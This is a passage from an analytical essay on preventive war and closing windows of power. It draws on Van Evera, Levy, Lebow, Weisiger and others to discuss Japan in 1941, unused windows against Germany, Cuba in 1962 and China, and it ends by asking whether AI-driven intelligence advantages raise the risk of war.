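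Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, examines 88 uses of force since 1945 and finds serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. In many cases he finds no evidence that the leaders who started the fighting had tried to assess the balance of power, and leaders who never assess it can hardly be reacting to a change in it. This is a serious problem for theories in which states calculate when to attack, but less so for the view that leaders act on windows they have imagined.

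Van Evera tested how windows affected leaders in Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. He found that leaders who saw large windows considered attacking, distrusted agreements and hurried their diplomacy, and that they did so more as the windows opened. He did not test whether wars are more common where windows are larger, because that would require measuring windows throughout history. He also picked these cases partly because the windows in Germany and Japan were so large, so his tests show that windows can influence leaders but don't establish how often they do.

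### Japan in 1941, coded five ways

In 1941 Japan had a naval advantage in the Pacific, which American shipbuilding would erase between 1942 and 1944. In July the United States stopped selling Japan oil, leaving it with enough for two years at most. Japanese planners also wanted to attack in winter, when the Soviet Union could not easily strike them from the north. General Hideki Tojo, the prime minister, warned in November that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

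These deadlines hurried the decision. At the end of October, when ministers asked for one more day to think, Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. According to Van Evera, the top policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

| Coding | Reason |
|---|---|
| Preventive | Japan expected to grow weaker and to have to fight later anyway |
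| Not preemptive | Japan was not responding to an imminent American attack |
| Fought for security | The oil embargo threatened to leave Japan's navy helpless |
| Aggression | Japan wanted to overturn the order in Asia, and the United States did not |
| Not a separate war | Some databases treat the Second World War as one conflict that began in Europe |

Van Evera would choose the first coding, and both he and Reiter accept the second. Lebow chooses the third, but says Japan created the dilemma itself, because there would have been no embargo if it had not invaded China. The fourth follows from applying Lindley's rule to the Pacific war by itself. The fifth removes Japan's decision from the count. It can also produce strange results. Lindley notes that by one database's strict rules, Poland started the Second World War.

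The first four codings are compatible, because they describe different stages of the same decision. Japan's ambitions in China created the conflict, and the closing window persuaded its leaders to attack in December. Van Evera argues that this timing may have decided whether there was a war. Japan's plan assumed that Germany would win in Europe, which looked much less likely by the spring of 1942. If he is right, a few months' delay would have removed Japan's reason to fight, and a window that seems to explain only the timing of an attack can sometimes explain the war itself.

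### Mixed motives and convenient explanations

A count also depends on how important the preventive motive must be for a war to qualify. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If the motive must be enough to cause a war by itself, Levy counts none. He thinks prevention may have been a necessary cause of Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, but not the only one. Van Evera considers sufficiency too strict a test, since hardly any war has a single cause. A better test for judging whether an intelligence lead is dangerous is whether the war would have happened without it, though historians can seldom be sure.

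Leaders' statements at the time are often the best evidence of their motives, but leaders had reasons to exaggerate the danger of waiting. In August 1939 Hitler justified the coming invasion of Poland to his generals by predicting that the Poles would strike once he turned west to fight France. He had wanted for years to conquer land in the east, so he probably said this to win over nervous officers. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who had been German chancellor in 1914, said in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". By then he had good reason to prefer that explanation to ambition. Levy notes that American leaders used public fear of an Iraqi bomb as a main argument for war in 1991 and especially in 2003.

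Private records made before a decision are better evidence, and a change in behaviour as a window opens is better still. Van Evera's account of Japan is persuasive partly because Japan fought a limited regional war until its window opened, then attacked the United States, which had about ten times Japan's industrial power.

### Windows that nobody used

In 1930 Britain and France together spent about six times as much on their armed forces as Germany did. By 1933 they spent only twice as much, and two years later Germany had overtaken them. Britain and France could have attacked during those years but did not. The Nazi propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said that France should have. Levy attributes Britain's restraint largely to a belief that Germany's advantage would be temporary. He also cites Scott Silverstone, who argues that British leaders feared a preventive war in 1936 would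 leave Europe with an unstable and illegitimate peace.

Britain and France's chance to fight Germany early is well known because they had to fight it later on worse terms. If Germany had stayed peaceful, few people would remember that chance. Lists of wars leave out windows that closed without a war, and unused intelligence leads are even easier to miss because governments keep them secret.

In a well-documented case from October 1962, the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba without Moscow knowing. For the first three days, most of Kennedy's advisers found the case for bombing them compelling. They changed their minds on the fourth and fifth days, as they worked out the idea of a naval quarantine. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that a decision on the first day might have been far riskier. The intelligence lead helped keep the peace in this case by giving the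 Americans time to think in private.

Nobody can say how dangerous a typical closing window is without counting the windows in which no state attacked. Suppose closing windows caused all 23 of Lindley's wars. States would have attacked in almost a quarter of such windows if there were 100 between 1816 and 1997, but in about 1% if there were 2,000. Even 1% might be a high rate compared with periods when no window was closing, so a proper test would need to count those periods too.

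### China's uses of force

China has fought often enough for scholars to look for a pattern in one government's behaviour. In *Windows and War*, Christensen argues that China's leaders have used force when they saw trends turning against them. If so, they might attack even when their forces are weak, because they expect to be worse off later.

Other scholars stress warnings that failed. Godwin and Miller, in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, argue that Beijing first threatens an opponent to deter it, then fights if the threat fails. They find this pattern in Korea in 1950 and in the later conflicts with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. Whiting, in *China's Use of Force, 1950-96, and Taiwan*, studied eight military engagements and concluded that China balanced taking risks with managing them, and so avoided both defeat and escalation.

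These explanations are compatible, since a bad trend may explain why Beijing cared about a dispute and a failed warning may explain when it fought. In Korea, a closing window on the American side made it harder for China to deliver a warning. After landing at Inchon in September 1950, the United States wanted to destroy the North Korean army before it could regroup. Within 12 days of the landing, President Truman decided to cross into the North, before China had conveyed a clear warning. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often Chinese leaders saw trends turning against them and did not fight, which a study of conflicts alone cannot show.

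According to The Wire's *How China Chooses War and Why India Should Worry*, an article on a 2026 book by Vijay Gokhale, China went to war five times in its first three decades and has fought no major war since. Christensen's argument would predict this, because China has grown stronger for most of the period since. But The Wire attributes the change to a preference for limited military pressure short of war. If Christensen is right, a long economic decline in China would be a more worrying sign than another group of spy satellites.

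### Why a small share of wars can matter so much

Most counts of wars give a border clash the same weight as a world war. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) examines why some wars become much worse than others. Only 10% of the wars between states over the past two centuries were both intense and longer than a year, but they caused 86% of all battle deaths.

He argues that commitment problems tend to produce these wars. If two states fight because they disagree about who is stronger, they gradually learn the answer by fighting and can settle. A state that fights because it fears decline will still fear it after a few battles, so it needs a victory large enough to prevent the decline. The state it attacked may conclude that the attacker will never keep a promise, and may refuse to stop fighting until it has removed the attacker's government.

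An intelligence lead could lead to two kinds of war. If a rival makes a poor offer because it doesn't know about the lead, it will learn of its mistake in the first battles. If the state with the lead attacks because it expects to be permanently weaker later, the war may be much harder to end. Weisiger's argument therefore means that a low count of preventive wars is not very reassuring. It does not show that most preventive wars become long, however, and the two world wars account for a large part of the deaths.

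### Intelligence leads in the historical record

The index that Lindley used combines population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, number of soldiers and military spending. Like other statistical measures of national power, it leaves out what governments knew about each other.

Among the older wars, Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 come closest to strikes driven by an intelligence lead. Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft on the first day and lost only 19 of its own, which required knowing where the Egyptian aircraft would be. But the pressure to attack quickly came from the Arab armies gathering on Israel's borders, and Israeli officers thought each day of delay would mean another 200 casualties. Japan was under pressure to attack before Russia finished the Trans-Siberian Railway. In both wars good intelligence made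 an early attack more promising, but neither country attacked mainly because it was about to lose that intelligence.

Israel's rigged pagers were different because Israel was about to lose the access they gave it. Few of the wars in these studies began because a state was about to lose such access, and almost none involved AI. Lindley's list ends in 1997, two decades before Project Maven. Long-run averages can't show whether AI makes intelligence leads more likely to cause war, but they suggest that states have usually had other reasons to fight, even when waiting would have weakened their position.
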